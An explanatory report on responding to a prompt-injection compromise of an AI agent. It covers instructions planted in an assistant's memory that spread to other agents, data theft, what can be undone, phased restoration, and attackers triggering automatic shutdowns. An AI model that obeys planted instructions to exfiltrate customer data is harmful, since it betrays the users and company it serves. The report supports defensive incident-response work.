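Finding every copy of the planted request is harder than deleting the first. The assistant may have summarised the request in its own words, so a search for the attacker's wording would miss it. It may also have passed the summary to another agent. Restoring the assistant's memory from a backup made before the attack would remove all the copies stored there, but also everything useful the assistant had saved since. Choosing the right backup also requires knowing when the attack began, which may be weeks before anyone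 noticed it.

The framework advises trying to reproduce the attack after the clean-up. The furniture company could restart the assistant with its ability to send email turned off, then repeat the request that led to the theft. It should do this several times, because one harmless response doesn't show that the planted text is gone.

### What the company can undo

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved properly, but this doesn't reverse what the agent did to other systems.

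| What the agent did | Can the company reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | Yes, if it has a good backup | The loss of changes made since the backup |
| Changed a customer record | Yes, if the database keeps earlier versions | Decisions that staff made using the false record |
| Exposed a password or key | It can replace the credential | Anything the attacker opened with it |
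| Sent a payment | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Money that the recipient has already moved |
| Emailed customers' details to a stranger | No | The stranger's copy |

Restoring a whole database to an earlier time is risky because it also erases legitimate changes made since then. Staff can reverse the agent's changes individually if the logs identify them, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

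Before restoring service, the company has to close the route the attacker used. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends bringing functions back in phases, with closer monitoring. The sales assistant might first return with permission to read enquiries but not to search for customers or send email. Staff should also try the old credentials at each service, as Cline now does, to confirm they no longer work.

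### Automatic shutdown

Software can stop an agent within seconds, while an analyst may need several minutes just to read the alarm. The Drift and Binance thefts show how much an attacker can take in that time. But when software stops agents automatically, a false alarm also stops legitimate work.

The company in the earlier example has a detector that raises about 50 false alarms a day. If each alarm pauses a single task for half an hour while someone checks it, the company can probably tolerate the delay. Pausing every agent each time would leave the agents running for an average of about 29 minutes between half-hour stoppages, so they would be idle about half the time.

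An attacker might also trigger a shutdown. Microsoft can automatically block agents it rates as risky, and repeated failed attempts to open resources are one of the signals it uses. An outsider could plant an instruction that makes an agent try to open files it has no permission to read. The attempts would fail, but the agent might lose access to everything else. Parecki identifies a similar danger in global token revocation, since anyone able to send a revocation request could log a user out everywhere.

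The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automatic responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". For the furniture company, that could mean holding emails to new addresses in a queue while the assistant keeps answering questions. A false alarm would delay a few messages, so an attacker would gain little by triggering one. The hold would not stop somebody who had stolen the database token, so a credible sign of theft would still justify revoking the token.

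The Coalition for Secure AI's sample procedure for prompt injection also bases the response on where the injected instruction came from. It calls for suspending the session if a user typed the instruction, filtering or removing the passage if it came from a retrieved document, and disabling the agent if the instruction was in its configuration. This would make it harder for someone who can only write a web page to shut down the agent for everyone.

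### Published guidance and how well it has held up

Most of the published guidance adapts ordinary incident response to AI. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit security project, is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. It has separate sections on attacks against AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives a conceptual framework for extending an organisation's existing procedures.

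The May 2026 guidance from the six government agencies covers permissions and monitoring at length, but its only line on procedures for a compromised agent is an instruction to develop and test them. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework covers these procedures in much more detail, but its samples for prompt injection and poisoned memory don't include revoking the agent's tokens. The framework mentions revoking keys elsewhere, so a team that followed only the samples could miss that step.

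Some response targets are also too slow for theft through an agent. The consultancy RockCyber describes an early OWASP playbook for agent add-ons that allows one hour to respond to a critical attack in progress. In that time, Cloudflare's attackers could have repeated their export about 17 times.

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's blog post, argues that containment is the easy part and takes minutes. It says that classifying the incident and reconstructing what the agent did are harder, partly because there is often no attacker. The claim about classification and reconstruction is convincing, because investigators depend heavily on logs that the company must have set up beforehand. The claim about containment is too optimistic, since ERNW found that a revoked account's access tokens could keep working for up to 90 minutes.

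ERNW measured only one step of the response, on one company's systems, so its results don't show whether teams that follow the guidance recover faster or miss less. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises as well as practical drills. A useful drill for an agent would be to plant a harmless instruction in its memory, copy one of its tokens and ask the response team to deal with both. The organisers could then time how long the copied token kept working and check whether the instruction came back after a restart.
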